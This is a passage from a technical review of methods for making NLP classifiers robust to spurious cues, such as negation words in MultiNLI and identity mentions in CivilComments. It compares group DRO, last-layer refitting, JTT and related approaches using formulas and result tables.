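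Resampling didn't help on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues used it to train BERT and got a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for standard training with the same amount of tuning. Average accuracy also fell, from 82.8% to 81.2%. In *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) found that resampling also lowered RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy, from 70.8% to 67.0%. They used nine groups because they split the negation words into two sets.

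Discarding data did slightly better, with a worst-group accuracy of 68.9% on MultiNLI, as listed in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022).

Sagawa and colleagues suspect that resampling overemphasized the rare group at the expense of the others. Repetition may be part of the problem. Over the equivalent of three passes through the data, BERT trains on each entailment with negation about 68 times, so it could easily memorise all 1,521. Once it has, their loss is close to zero, and weighting them heavily has little effect. Discarding examples avoids this repetition, which may be why it works better despite using so little data.

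In CivilComments, a comment that mentions both Black and LGBTQ people belongs to more than one group, so it has no single group weight. Koh and colleagues avoided this problem by making Black the only identity they used to define groups, but their results were no better than with class balancing.

### Group DRO

Group DRO doesn't fix the weights in advance. Its aim is to make the loss of the worst group as low as possible:

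$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \max_{g} L_g(\theta)$$

*L*<sub>g</sub> is the average training loss in group *g*. A low value for the worst group protects against any change in how common the groups are. If new data contain the groups in proportions *q*, the average loss is a weighted mean of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them:

$$\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta) \leq \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

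One way to train for this is to work only on the group that currently has the highest loss. An earlier algorithm chose groups in this way, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm keeps a weight for every group and changes the weights gradually. With small batches of examples, one step looks like this:

1. Compute each group's average loss on the batch.
2. Multiply each group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with its loss, $q'_g = q_g \, e^{\eta L_g}$, where η is a step size.
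3. Divide the new weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the network to lower the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$.

The table shows one update for the six MultiNLI groups. The losses are invented, the weights start equal, and η is 0.5, which is large enough to make the change visible after one step.

| Group | Weight in standard training | Loss | Starting weight | After step 2 | After step 3 |
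|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, no negation | 0.279 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.214 | 0.152 |
| Contradiction, negation | 0.054 | 0.2 | 0.167 | 0.184 | 0.131 |
| Entailment, no negation | 0.327 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.214 | 0.152 |
| Entailment, negation | 0.007 | 1.0 | 0.167 | 0.275 | 0.196 |
| Neutral, no negation | 0.323 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.214 | 0.152 |
| Neutral, negation | 0.010 | 1.2 | 0.167 | 0.304 | 0.216 |

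For entailment with negation, the calculation is 0.167 × e<sup>0.5</sup> = 0.275. The six values after step 2 add up to 1.405, and 0.275 / 1.405 = 0.196.

With equal starting weights, group DRO begins as ordinary group balancing and then moves away from it. If the losses stayed the same for ten steps, neutral pairs with negation would have 68% of the weight and contradictions with negation less than 1%. In real training, the weight of neutral pairs with negation grows more slowly as the network improves on them, and other groups can catch up.

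The weight updates add less than 5% to the training time. For convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global minimum, Sagawa and colleagues proved that the algorithm approaches the best possible worst-group loss, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T* after *T* steps. BERT's loss is not convex, so the evidence for BERT comes from experiments.

### Why group DRO needs early stopping

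Group DRO changes nothing if the network can fit all the training data. A network from standard training then has zero loss in every group, so it is already a perfect solution for group DRO. The algorithm multiplies each group's weight by e<sup>0</sup> = 1, which leaves the weights unchanged.

BERT came close to this situation in Sagawa and colleagues' 20-pass runs on MultiNLI, but not in their three-pass runs. The table adds group DRO results to those for standard training.

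| Method | Passes | Training, average | Training, worst group | Test, average | Test, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 20 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 20 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 82.0% | 66.4% |
| Standard training | 3 | 91.5% | 78.6% | 82.8% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO | 3 | 86.1% | 83.3% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Group DRO alone raised worst-group test accuracy by 0.7 points and early stopping alone raised it by 0.3 points, but using both raised it by 12 points.

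Sagawa and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. A network that can't fit every example has to do worse on some. Unlike group DRO, standard training gives up accuracy on the small groups. On MultiNLI, the trade-off explains only part of group DRO's gain. After three passes, its advantage in the worst group is 4.7 points on the training data but 11.7 points on the test data, so its training performance must also have carried over better to new pairs.

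Early stopping and a penalty on large weights can both keep a network from fitting its training data perfectly. The penalty worked well on two image datasets, but when Sagawa and colleagues tried seven penalty strengths for BERT on MultiNLI, none improved worst-group accuracy.

Group DRO still outperformed standard training after more tuning, by 77.7% to 66.4%. Sagawa and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on validation data to decide when to stop training each model, so even the standard model benefited from group labels.

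Group DRO's average accuracy was 1.4 points lower than that of standard training, or about 1,700 more errors on a test set of roughly 124,000 pairs. An 11-point gain in a group of 1,000 pairs corrects only about 110 errors. Group DRO therefore makes the classifier worse overall on data with the same mix of groups as MultiNLI. It is worth using if the rare groups are more common in practice, or if errors on them matter more.

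In Koh and colleagues' experiments on CivilComments, group DRO hardly improved on class balancing.

### Why fixed weights may not be enough

Group DRO ends up with a set of group weights. For convex losses, a researcher could in principle use those weights from the start, because Sagawa and colleagues proved that some weighting of the data always exists for which the group DRO solution also minimizes the weighted loss. But finding those weights is as hard as solving the group DRO problem itself, and weighting by inverse group size is not guaranteed to come close to them.

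For non-convex losses, suitable weights may not exist at all. Sagawa and colleagues showed this with a counterexample that has two data points and a single adjustable number θ. A simplified version needs only three values of θ:

| Value of θ | Loss on point 1 | Loss on point 2 | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| θ* | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| θ₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Group DRO chooses θ*, which has the lowest worst-case loss. For any weights on the two points that add up to 1, the weighted loss at θ* is 0.6. If point 1 has at least half the weight, the weighted loss at θ₁ is at most 0.5. If point 2 has more than half, the weighted loss at θ₂ is below 0.5. No choice of weights therefore makes θ* the best solution.

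This cannot happen with a convex loss. If θ* lies halfway between θ₁ and θ₂, the loss on each data point at θ* is at most the average of its values at θ₁ and θ₂, which is 0.5. The weighted loss at θ* is then also at most 0.5, so with equal weights θ* is as good as θ₁ or θ₂.

The example proves that fixed weights can fail, but resampling may have failed on MultiNLI for another reason. Equal group weights may have been the wrong weights, or the network may have memorised the examples it saw most often.

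### Refitting only the last layer

Group DRO changes the whole network during training. Kirichenko and colleagues proposed a cheaper method, DFR, which leaves almost all of the network alone:

1. Train the network normally, without group labels.
2. Remove its last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Run held-out examples through the frozen network and save the list of numbers, called features, that the last layer would have received.
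4. Keep all the examples from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
5. Fit a new last layer to the features of these examples by logistic regression.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 ten times with different random draws, and average the ten layers.

The new layer gives each label *c* a probability based on the features *e(x)*:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(w_c \cdot e(x) + b_c)}{\sum_{k} \exp(w_k \cdot e(x) + b_k)}$$

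Fitting also includes a penalty on the absolute size of the weights *w*, which can set the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero. Only the strength of this penalty needs tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues chose it by fitting on half of the validation data and measuring worst-group accuracy on the other half.

For MultiNLI, the held-out data are the 82,462 validation pairs. The smallest group has 613 pairs, so each fit uses 613 from each of the six groups, or 3,678 in total. The new layer has 2,307 parameters, compared with about 110 million in BERT.

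Refitting the last layer on group-balanced data can work if the network already computes a feature that predicts the label and merely gives the cue too much weight. Suppose a network has one feature *r*, which is 1 if the hypothesis contradicts the premise and −1 otherwise, and another feature *a*, which is 1 if the hypothesis contains a negation word and 0 otherwise. The last layer predicts "contradiction" if 2*r* + 3*a* is above zero. For a neutral pair whose hypothesis contains "nothing", the score is −2 + 3 = 1, so the network wrongly predicts "contradiction". In group-balanced data, *a* doesn't predict the label, so refitting might change the score to 2*r* + 0.2*a*. The same pair then scores −1.8, and the prediction is right. If the network had never computed *r*, refitting the last layer could not have fixed the error.

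Kirichenko and colleagues found direct evidence for such features in images. They used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where the background is a spurious cue for the type of bird. A normally trained network had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained without backgrounds. The first network had learned to recognise the birds, but the backgrounds overrode that information in its predictions.

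Blanking out the negation in a sentence changes its meaning, so for text the evidence is instead that refitting works. Kirichenko and colleagues tested BERT on both datasets. For CivilComments, they used all 16 overlapping groups and built the balanced data by counting each comment towards the smallest group it belongs to.

| Last layer | MultiNLI, worst group | MultiNLI, average | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, average |
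|---|---|---|---|---|
| From standard training | 65.9% | 82.8% | 55.6% | 92.1% |
| Refit on training data | 71.5% | 82.5% | 58.0% | 92.0% |
| Refit on training data, after training the network without the minority groups | 73.0% | 82.2% | 66.5% | 85.9% |
| Refit on held-out data | 74.7% | 82.1% | 70.1% | 87.2% |

Refitting on held-out data raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by 8.8 points and lowered average accuracy by 0.7 points. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy more on this dataset but also lowered average accuracy more.

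Held-out data matter because the network has already fit its training examples. Its features for a memorised exception probably encode the correct label, so a new last layer can classify that exception correctly without giving the cue less weight. This would explain why refitting on training data hardly helped on CivilComments. It would also explain the odd result in the third row, where the network did better after refitting if it had never seen the minority groups. That network's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 8.4% without refitting and 66.5% with it, so its features still contained much of the information needed to classify those groups.

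In CivilComments, group-balanced data contain as many toxic comments as harmless ones, so DFR also corrects for the rarity of toxic comments. Koh and colleagues' class-balanced DistilBERT did almost as well in the worst group (69.2%) and had a higher average accuracy. The base models differ, but most of DFR's 14.5-point gain could come from balancing the labels rather than from reducing reliance on identity terms.

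### Whether group DRO learns better features

If normally trained networks already have good features, group DRO might work mainly by changing the last layer. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022). They trained networks with standard training, class reweighting, group reweighting and group DRO, then refitted the last layer of each with DFR. If group DRO produced better features, its networks would still outperform the others after refitting.

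After Izmailov and colleagues refitted the last layer, no method improved on standard training by more than one or two points across four image datasets and the two text datasets. On Waterbirds, group DRO beat standard training by 90.6% to 68.8% before refitting, but standard training was slightly ahead afterward, at 91.1% compared with 90%. For CivilComments, the researchers used only four groups, based on the label and whether a comment mentions any of the eight identities.

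Two other results support the same conclusion. On most of the datasets, DFR couldn't improve the best group DRO models, which suggests that their last layers were already close to optimal. When group DRO models got worse late in training, DFR could recover much of the lost accuracy. Early stopping may therefore matter because long training increases the cue's weight in the last layer without destroying the features that DFR uses.

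On MultiNLI, DFR's 74.7% is three points below the 77.7% that Sagawa and colleagues report for group DRO. Group DRO may have learned slightly better features, but the gap doesn't prove it, because the two models had different training settings and DFR fits its last layer to a few thousand pairs.

Refitting the last layer also can't recover information that earlier layers have dropped. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes lose important attributes this way. They refit a classifier on selected features from all layers and report significantly higher worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

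### Whitening the features first

Even with good features, logistic regression can rely on the wrong ones. Fitting usually includes a penalty on the squared weights, and a feature that varies a lot needs only a small weight to affect the score. If one feature has a standard deviation of 10 and another has a standard deviation of 1, a weight of 0.1 on the first has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the second. The penalty for the first is then a hundredth as large.

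Holstege and colleagues remove this preference by whitening the features, which means centring them, removing the correlations between them and scaling each resulting direction to a variance of 1. In the whitened coordinates *v*, the original penalty is

$$\tau \sum_j \frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

where λ<sub>j</sub> is the variance of the features along direction *j* before whitening, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Directions with a large variance are cheap to use. After whitening, every λ is 1 and all directions cost the same. Scaling each feature separately is not enough, because features that vary together still form a direction with a large variance.

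Whitening doesn't require group labels. It can help with a spurious cue only if the cue lies in a high-variance direction, as the background seems to in Waterbirds. On that dataset, whitening before fitting a last layer on the ordinary training data raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points. Whitening also improved DFR there.

On MultiNLI, whitening made no significant difference to worst-group accuracy, either with the ordinary training data or with DFR. It did shift the fitted layer towards directions with less variance, as intended. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a simple feature in this sense, and that a classifier may need it to judge entailment. They did not test CivilComments.

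### Badly drawn and uncertain groups

Group balancing, group DRO and DFR all assume that each example's group is known and that the groups separate the cue from the label. Zhou and colleagues show how group DRO can fail when they don't. In their example, a cue *S* and a label *Y* can each be 0 or 1, and the training data consist of two equally large groups:

| | Share with *Y* = 1 when *S* = 0 | Share with *Y* = 1 when *S* = 1 |
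|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Group 2 | 0% | 50% |

In group 1, *S* = 1 always goes with *Y* = 1. More weight on group 2 weakens that link, but strengthens the one between *S* = 0 and *Y* = 0. If both values of *S* are equally common in each group and group 1 has weight *q*, then

$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = 1) - P(Y = 1 \mid S = 0) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{q}{2}\right) - \tfrac{q}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

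The cue is exactly as informative for every value of *q*, so no weighting of these two groups can remove it.

Zhou and colleagues built a similarly misleading training set from MultiNLI. They put all the pairs without negation in one group. The second group combined contradictions that contain "nobody" or "nothing" with entailed and neutral pairs that contain "no" or "never". The third combined contradictions that contain "no" or "never" with entailed and neutral pairs that contain "nobody" or "nothing". As a result, every pair with "nothing" in the second group is a contradiction, as is every pair with "never" in the third.

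Their alternative, group-conditional DRO or GC-DRO, also weights examples within each group. About once per pass, it gives extra weight to the examples with the highest loss in each group. The share that gets extra weight is smaller in larger groups. With this experiment's settings, it is about 2% of the pairs without negation and about 20% of the pairs in each of the other two groups.

The table shows results for RoBERTa, always tested on the nine correctly drawn groups.

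| Method | Training groups | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 70.8% | 86.2% |
| Group DRO | correctly drawn | 77.9% | 85.2% |
| Group DRO | badly drawn | 69.7% | 85.0% |
| GC-DRO | badly drawn | 75.3% | 84.8% |

With the bad groups, group DRO lost all of its advantage over standard training, while GC-DRO kept most of it. GC-DRO works here because the high-loss examples in a group often go against the cue. But mislabeled examples also have a high loss, so GC-DRO could give them extra weight too.

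Zhou and colleagues deliberately made the MultiNLI groups difficult. They also tested a more natural case, a dataset of tweets grouped only by an automatic guess at the writer's dialect. On this dataset, GC-DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 34.3% to 48.4%, but average accuracy fell from 79.7% to 72.0%.

Another problem is uncertainty about which group an example belongs to. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, let an example belong partly to several groups. Their method, PG-DRO, first trains a classifier on a small set with group labels to estimate the probability that the cue is present. It then runs group DRO with these probabilities as weights:

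$$L_g = \frac{1}{\tilde{n}_g} \sum_i Q_{ig} \, \ell_i + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde{n}_g}}, \qquad \tilde{n}_g = \sum_i Q_{ig}$$

*Q*<sub>ig</sub> is the estimated probability that example *i* belongs to group *g*, and ℓ<sub>i</sub> is its loss. The last term, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced, treats the loss of small groups as slightly higher than their training loss, because networks overfit small groups more easily. *C* sets the size of this correction.

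An invented example is the harmless comment "My in-laws still light the candles every Friday night". If the classifier gives a 60% chance that it mentions a religious identity, 60% of the comment's loss counts towards harmless comments that mention an identity and 40% towards those that don't.

| Method | Examples with group labels | MultiNLI, worst group | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
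| Standard training | none | 66.4% | 58.4% |
| Group DRO | training and validation sets | 77.5% | 69.1% |
| PG-DRO | validation set | 78.9% | 73.6% |

Ghosal and Li treated a mention of any of the eight identities as the cue in CivilComments, so their results may not be comparable with those for 16 groups. Their method's lead on MultiNLI is small relative to the variation between runs, and it can't come from resolving ambiguous groups, because a pair either contains one of the four negation words or doesn't. The 4.5-point gain on CivilComments fits the method's purpose better, because raters did disagree about whether a comment mentions an identity.

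### The cost of group labels

A program can produce group labels for MultiNLI by searching each hypothesis for the four negation words, whereas group labels for CivilComments required crowd workers. A method that needs fewer group labels therefore saves effort on CivilComments but hardly any on MultiNLI.

Group DRO uses group labels for the training and validation sets, which together contain 314,218 comments in CivilComments-WILDS. DFR and PG-DRO need them only for the 45,180 validation comments. Ghosal and Li tested PG-DRO with even fewer labels on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs in which gender is a spurious cue for hair colour. With group labels for 988 photographs, PG-DRO reached 89.4% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 88.7% for group DRO with labels for all 182,637. They did not repeat this test on text.

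Collecting a balanced set can require reading many more examples than the set contains. People labelling random MultiNLI pairs would need to read about 136 to find each entailment with negation, or about 83,000 to find the 613 that DFR uses. A keyword search could reduce this work, but it would miss identity mentions that use unexpected words.

### What happens if the named cue is wrong

Someone also has to decide which cue the groups should represent. Sagawa and colleagues tested an imperfect choice on CelebA by replacing gender with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and adding four attributes that were not the spurious cue, such as glasses and smiling. Together with hair colour, these made 64 groups. Group DRO reached 78.9% accuracy in the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% when it used gender and 37.8% for standard training.

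An approximate cue can therefore be good enough when it is a close substitute for the real one, as lipstick is for gender in photographs of celebrities. Mentions of one identity are a much poorer substitute for mentions of another. When Koh and colleagues used only mentions of Black people to define groups, accuracy fell for some other groups.

MultiNLI has a similar gap, since its four-word list leaves out "not". A contradiction whose only negation is "not" is therefore in the same group as contradictions with no negation, and the same is true of neutral pairs. Group balancing changes the weight of each group but not the share of its sentences that contain "not". Group DRO does not directly penalize reliance on "not" as long as the average loss in each group is low.

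Worst-group accuracy could easily miss this failure. Neutral pairs with "not" are a small part of the 66,630 neutral training pairs without a listed negation word, and presumably also of the matching test group. A model could get many of the pairs with "not" wrong and still have high accuracy on that group.

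## Training experiments that do without group labels

Group balancing and group DRO need a group label for every training example, so someone has to name the cue in advance. Several methods use a model's mistakes in place of these labels. A classifier that treats "never" as a sign of contradiction gets most contradictions with "never" right, but many neutral and entailed pairs with "never" wrong. Examples that go against the cue are therefore overrepresented among its errors. Giving those errors extra weight in training partly balances the groups, without anyone having to list the negation words.

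This works only if the first model still makes mistakes on its training data. After 20 passes through MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues' BERT misclassified about one training pair in a thousand, which leaves the second model almost no errors to learn from. Researchers therefore stop training the first model early, use a weaker one, or give it only part of the input.

### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed the simplest version, JTT:

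1. Train a model normally for a few passes.
2. Collect the error set *E*, which contains every training example that this model misclassifies.
3. Train a second model on all the data, with λ copies of each example in the error set.

The second model minimizes

$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell_i + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell_i$$

where ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the loss on example *i*. With λ = 1, this is standard training. On both text datasets, the best settings were two passes for the first model and λ = 6.

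Liu and colleagues compared JTT with two older methods that also work without group labels in training. CVaR DRO trains on whichever fixed share of the examples has the highest loss at the moment. Learning from Failure (LfF) trains two models side by side and pushes the first towards easy examples. If the two models give the correct label probabilities *b* and *d*, the example's weight in training the second model is

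$$\frac{\log b}{\log b + \log d}$$

With *d* = 0.5, an example that is hard for the first model (*b* = 0.1) gets a weight of 0.77, and an easy one (*b* = 0.95) gets 0.07.

| Method | MultiNLI, worst group | MultiNLI, average | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 67.9% | 82.4% | 57.4% | 92.6% |
| CVaR DRO | 68.0% | 82.0% | 60.5% | 92.5% |
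| LfF | 70.2% | 80.8% | 58.8% | 92.5% |
| JTT | 72.6% | 78.6% | 69.3% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO | 77.7% | 81.4% | 69.9% | 88.9% |

JTT closed about half of the gap in worst-group accuracy between standard training and group DRO on MultiNLI, and nearly all of it on CivilComments. On MultiNLI, JTT also lowered average accuracy by 3.8 points, or roughly 4,700 extra errors on the test set, while group DRO raised worst-group accuracy more and lowered average accuracy less.

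### What the error set contains

Liu and colleagues measured how over-represented each group is in the error set by dividing its share of the error set by its share of the training data, a ratio they call enrichment. The most enriched MultiNLI group, neutral examples with negation, was also the one on which standard training did worst.

The error set contained 67.1% of the neutral pairs with negation, and their enrichment was 2.2. Dividing the first number by the second gives the size of the whole error set, about 30% of the training data. Together with the group sizes that Holstege and colleagues listed, this is enough to estimate what JTT does to each group:

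| Group | Test accuracy, standard training | Enrichment | Training pairs | Estimated pairs in error set | Weight in second training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, negation | 67.9% | 2.2 | 1,992 | 1,340 | 8,700 |
| Contradiction, no negation | 77.0% | 1.35 | 57,498 | 23,700 | 175,900 |
| Entailment, negation | 80.4% | 1.14 | 1,521 | 530 | 4,200 |
| Neutral, no negation | 81.8% | 1.07 | 66,630 | 21,700 | 175,400 |
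| Entailment, no negation | 86.1% | 0.73 | 67,376 | 15,000 | 142,400 |
| Contradiction, negation | 94.5% | 0.19 | 11,158 | 650 | 14,400 |

The last column counts each pair in the error set six times and every other pair once. This reweighting makes the cue much weaker but does not remove it. Contradictions make up about 53% of the pairs with a listed negation word and 36% of those without one, compared with 76% and 30% before.

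Neutral pairs with negation still have less than 2% of the total weight, compared with 17% under group balancing. About 96% of the pairs in the error set have no listed negation word, and the first model got them wrong for other reasons. Giving them six times the weight may partly explain why average accuracy fell.

The error set on CivilComments is very different. All eight groups of toxic comments have an enrichment of about 8.5, whichever identity they mention, while all eight groups of harmless comments are between 0.03 and 0.09. These figures imply that the first model had learned to classify nearly every comment as harmless and missed about 97% of the toxic comments that mention an identity.

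JTT is then close to class balancing. The error set makes up about 11% of the training data, and a weight of 6 raises its share to about 43%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that balancing the labels gives a comparable result, and Koh and colleagues' class-balanced DistilBERT reached 69.2% worst-group accuracy, compared with 69.3% for JTT.

The error set also leaves out nearly all the examples that go against the identity cue. Liu and colleagues' standard model wrongly flagged 25.4% of harmless test comments that mention Black people, but fewer than 1% of such training comments were in the error set. JTT's result on CivilComments is therefore poor evidence that a first model's errors can replace identity labels.

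Two experiments on Waterbirds suggest that the mix of groups in the error set matters more than the exact examples. When Liu and colleagues replaced every example in the set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. It fell by 6 points when they removed all waterbirds on water from the set, which follow the cue but have the rarer label.

### Training against a cue-only model

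A product of experts uses the weaker model during training instead of before it. It pairs the main model with a cue-only model, which might see just the hypothesis, or just whether a negation word is present. This requires knowing roughly where the cue is, but no group labels. If the main model gives label *c* the probability *m*<sub>c</sub> and the cue-only model gives it *b*<sub>c</sub>, the combined prediction is

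$$p_c = \frac{m_c \, b_c}{\sum_k m_k \, b_k}$$

Training lowers the loss of the combined prediction, and afterwards only the main model is kept for use on new texts. The size of the training signal for the main model follows from the formula. Let *s*<sub>y</sub> be the main model's raw score for the correct label *y*, before the scores become probabilities. Then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_y} = p_y - 1$$

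Standard training uses *m*<sub>y</sub> in place of *p*<sub>y</sub>. The better the combined prediction is, the less the main model learns from the example.

For example, a cue-only model that has learned only how often each label occurs among pairs with a listed negation word would give a pair whose hypothesis contains "never" a 76.1% probability of contradiction, 13.6% of neutral and 10.4% of entailment. The main model might give the correct label a probability of 0.5 and each of the others 0.25.

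| Correct label | Combined probability of correct label | Signal in standard training | Signal in product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Neutral | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

The signal for the contradiction pair shrinks to about a quarter of its size, because the cue-only model already gives most of the probability to the correct label. The signal for the neutral pair grows by half. These effects are stronger when the cue-only model is more confident. If its input had been the whole hypothesis and it had given contradiction a probability of 98%, the signal for the contradiction pair would fall to 0.01.

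The method can't distinguish spurious cues from legitimate ones. If the cue-only model predicts a contradiction, the main model learns less from it, even when "never" creates the contradiction.

In a comparison by Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues, BERT scored 84.0% on MultiNLI's development set when trained as part of a product of experts, and 84.4% with standard training. On HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs, the product of experts raised accuracy from 62.9% to 66.5%. HANS pairs reuse the premise's words in the hypothesis, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", to test whether a model treats word overlap as a sign of entailment. Word overlap is a different MultiNLI cue from negation, so the gain provides little evidence about negation.

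### Forgettable examples

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues' own method uses results from the whole course of training. They call an example forgettable if the model classifies it correctly at some point and gets it wrong later, or never gets it right. They trained small networks on MultiNLI for five passes and recorded each example's result after every pass. For one network, which ignores word order, 63,390 of the 392,703 examples were forgettable.

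Among the forgettable examples, a negation word no longer points to contradiction. A word from Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues' six-word negation list appears in 9.9% of the forgettable contradictions and 11.5% of the other forgettable pairs, compared with 31.5% of contradictions and 10.4% of other pairs in the full training data.

They then fine-tuned BERT on all the data for three passes and on the forgettable examples alone for three more, at a lower learning rate. Accuracy on HANS rose from 62.9% to 70.5%, while accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.4% to 83.1%. Training on the same number of random examples in the second phase raised HANS accuracy only to 63.6%, so extra training doesn't explain the gain.

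The order of the two phases matters. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues also computed forgettable examples for BERT itself. A BERT model trained on only those 17,748 examples reached 49.6% accuracy on MultiNLI, compared with 74.7% for one trained on the same number of random examples.

Before the second phase, BERT could already separate many of the entailments in HANS from the other pairs, but only when the threshold for answering "entailment" was very high. After that phase, the ordinary threshold of 0.5 worked best. This fits the DFR experiments, in which a network had useful features but weighted them badly.

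The Hard part of MultiNLI, the pairs that Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, is a closer test of reliance on giveaway words. Using the forgettable examples from the network that ignores word order did not improve BERT's accuracy on these pairs. When Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues instead took forgettable examples from a network given only the hypothesis, BERT's accuracy rose from 76.5% to 78.0%. The weaker model's failures are useful only if it relies on the spurious cue being targeted, so choosing that model takes some knowledge of the cue.

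### Contrasting examples with each other

Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, use the first model's predictions to shape the second model's features directly. For each training example, called the anchor, their method draws two kinds of comparison example:

- Positives have the same label as the anchor but a different prediction from the first model.
- Negatives have a different label but the same prediction.

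Suppose the anchor is a harmless comment about a mosque that the first model called toxic. A positive would be a harmless comment that it called harmless, and a negative would be a toxic comment that it called toxic. Training pulls the anchor's features towards the positives and away from the negatives. For one positive, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{z \cdot z^+ / \tau}}{\sum_m e^{z \cdot z_m^+ / \tau} + \sum_n e^{z \cdot z_n^- / \tau}}$$

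Here *z* is the anchor's feature vector, scaled to length 1, *z*<sup>+</sup> and *z*<sup>−</sup> are the corresponding vectors for positives and negatives, and τ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The full objective combines this loss with the ordinary classification loss.

Zhang and colleagues also proved a bound on the gap between the worst group's loss and the average loss within one label. The gap is at most a constant times the largest average distance between the features of two groups, plus a term for sampling error. If harmless comments about Muslims and harmless comments about Christians have nearly the same features, the classifier can't treat them very differently.

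Zhang and colleagues' method raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 58.6% to 68.9%, slightly below JTT. Average accuracy fell from 92.1% to 81.7%, or about 13,900 more errors on the test set. Class balancing achieves similar worst-group accuracy with a much smaller drop in average accuracy. The method did much better on images. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, its worst-group accuracy was 7.3 points higher than JTT's, and its average accuracy was also higher. Zhang and colleagues did not test it on MultiNLI.

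### Searching for error-prone groups

Other methods learn the groups while they train the classifier. *AGRO* (Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues, 2022) alternates between training two networks. A grouping network gives each example a probability of belonging to each of several groups, and is trained to make the loss of the worst groups as high as possible. The classifier is then trained to lower that loss, as in group DRO.

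The grouping network takes as input the example's label, features from a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one, and the predictions of a normally trained classifier. Those predictions come from cross-validation, so the classifier was not trained on the example. With random starting values, the grouping network can put every example into one group, which reduces the method to standard training. Paranjape and colleagues avoid this by starting from clusters of similar examples with similar errors.

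The experiments used DeBERTa, a stronger pretrained model than BERT. Settings were chosen without group labels, except for group DRO. The "Label groups" column shows results for a version of group DRO whose only groups are the class labels.

| Test examples | Standard training | JTT | AGRO | Label groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, all | 87.0% | 79.6% | 85.3% | 86.4% | 84.8% |
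| Contradiction with negation | 75.8% | 71.9% | 82.3% | 76.1% | 84.2% |
| CivilComments, all | 92.9% | 73.9% | 91.2% | 88.0% | 82.0% |
| Toxic, mentions Black people | 58.3% | 40.7% | 72.0% | 88.7% | 71.7% |
| Toxic, mentions LGBTQ people | 53.1% | 43.6% | 66.2% | 78.4% | 83.8% |
| Toxic, mentions other religions | 53.1% | 34.0% | 66.7% | 84.4% | 82.1% |

AGRO's MultiNLI result is hard to interpret. Paranjape and colleagues name contradiction with negation as a group where models fail, but negation points to the correct label in this group, and Liu and colleagues' standard model got 94.5% of it right. A model could do better on this group by relying more on negation, so the figures aren't comparable with other worst-group results and don't show that AGRO reduces reliance on the cue.

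On CivilComments, AGRO improved on standard training in all three groups with little loss of average accuracy. But grouping comments only by toxicity label worked better in all three, again because the main problem in that dataset is that toxic comments are rare. The table has no results for harmless comments about these identities, so it can't show whether the models flagged more of them.

AGRO's groups can also reveal cues that nobody had listed. In a small study, people saw four examples from one group and had to pick which of two other examples belonged with them. They were right 70.1% of the time, against 50% for guessing. One MultiNLI group contained neutral examples with words like "only" and "solely", and another contained contradiction examples with antonyms.

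*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) also sets a second network against the classifier, but restricts what that network can do. The network, called the adversary, gives each example a weight *w* between 0 and 1, based on the classifier's features and the example's label. In one version it is a single linear layer that maximizes

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_i (\ell_i - \eta) \, w_i - \beta \lVert \theta_w \rVert^2$$

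The weighting rule raises its objective by giving high weights to examples whose loss is above the threshold η. The last term of the objective penalizes large values of the rule's parameters θ<sub>w</sub>, which keeps the rule simple. A simple rule can pick out harmless comments that mention a religion, but not a few hundred unrelated comments that share only a high loss.

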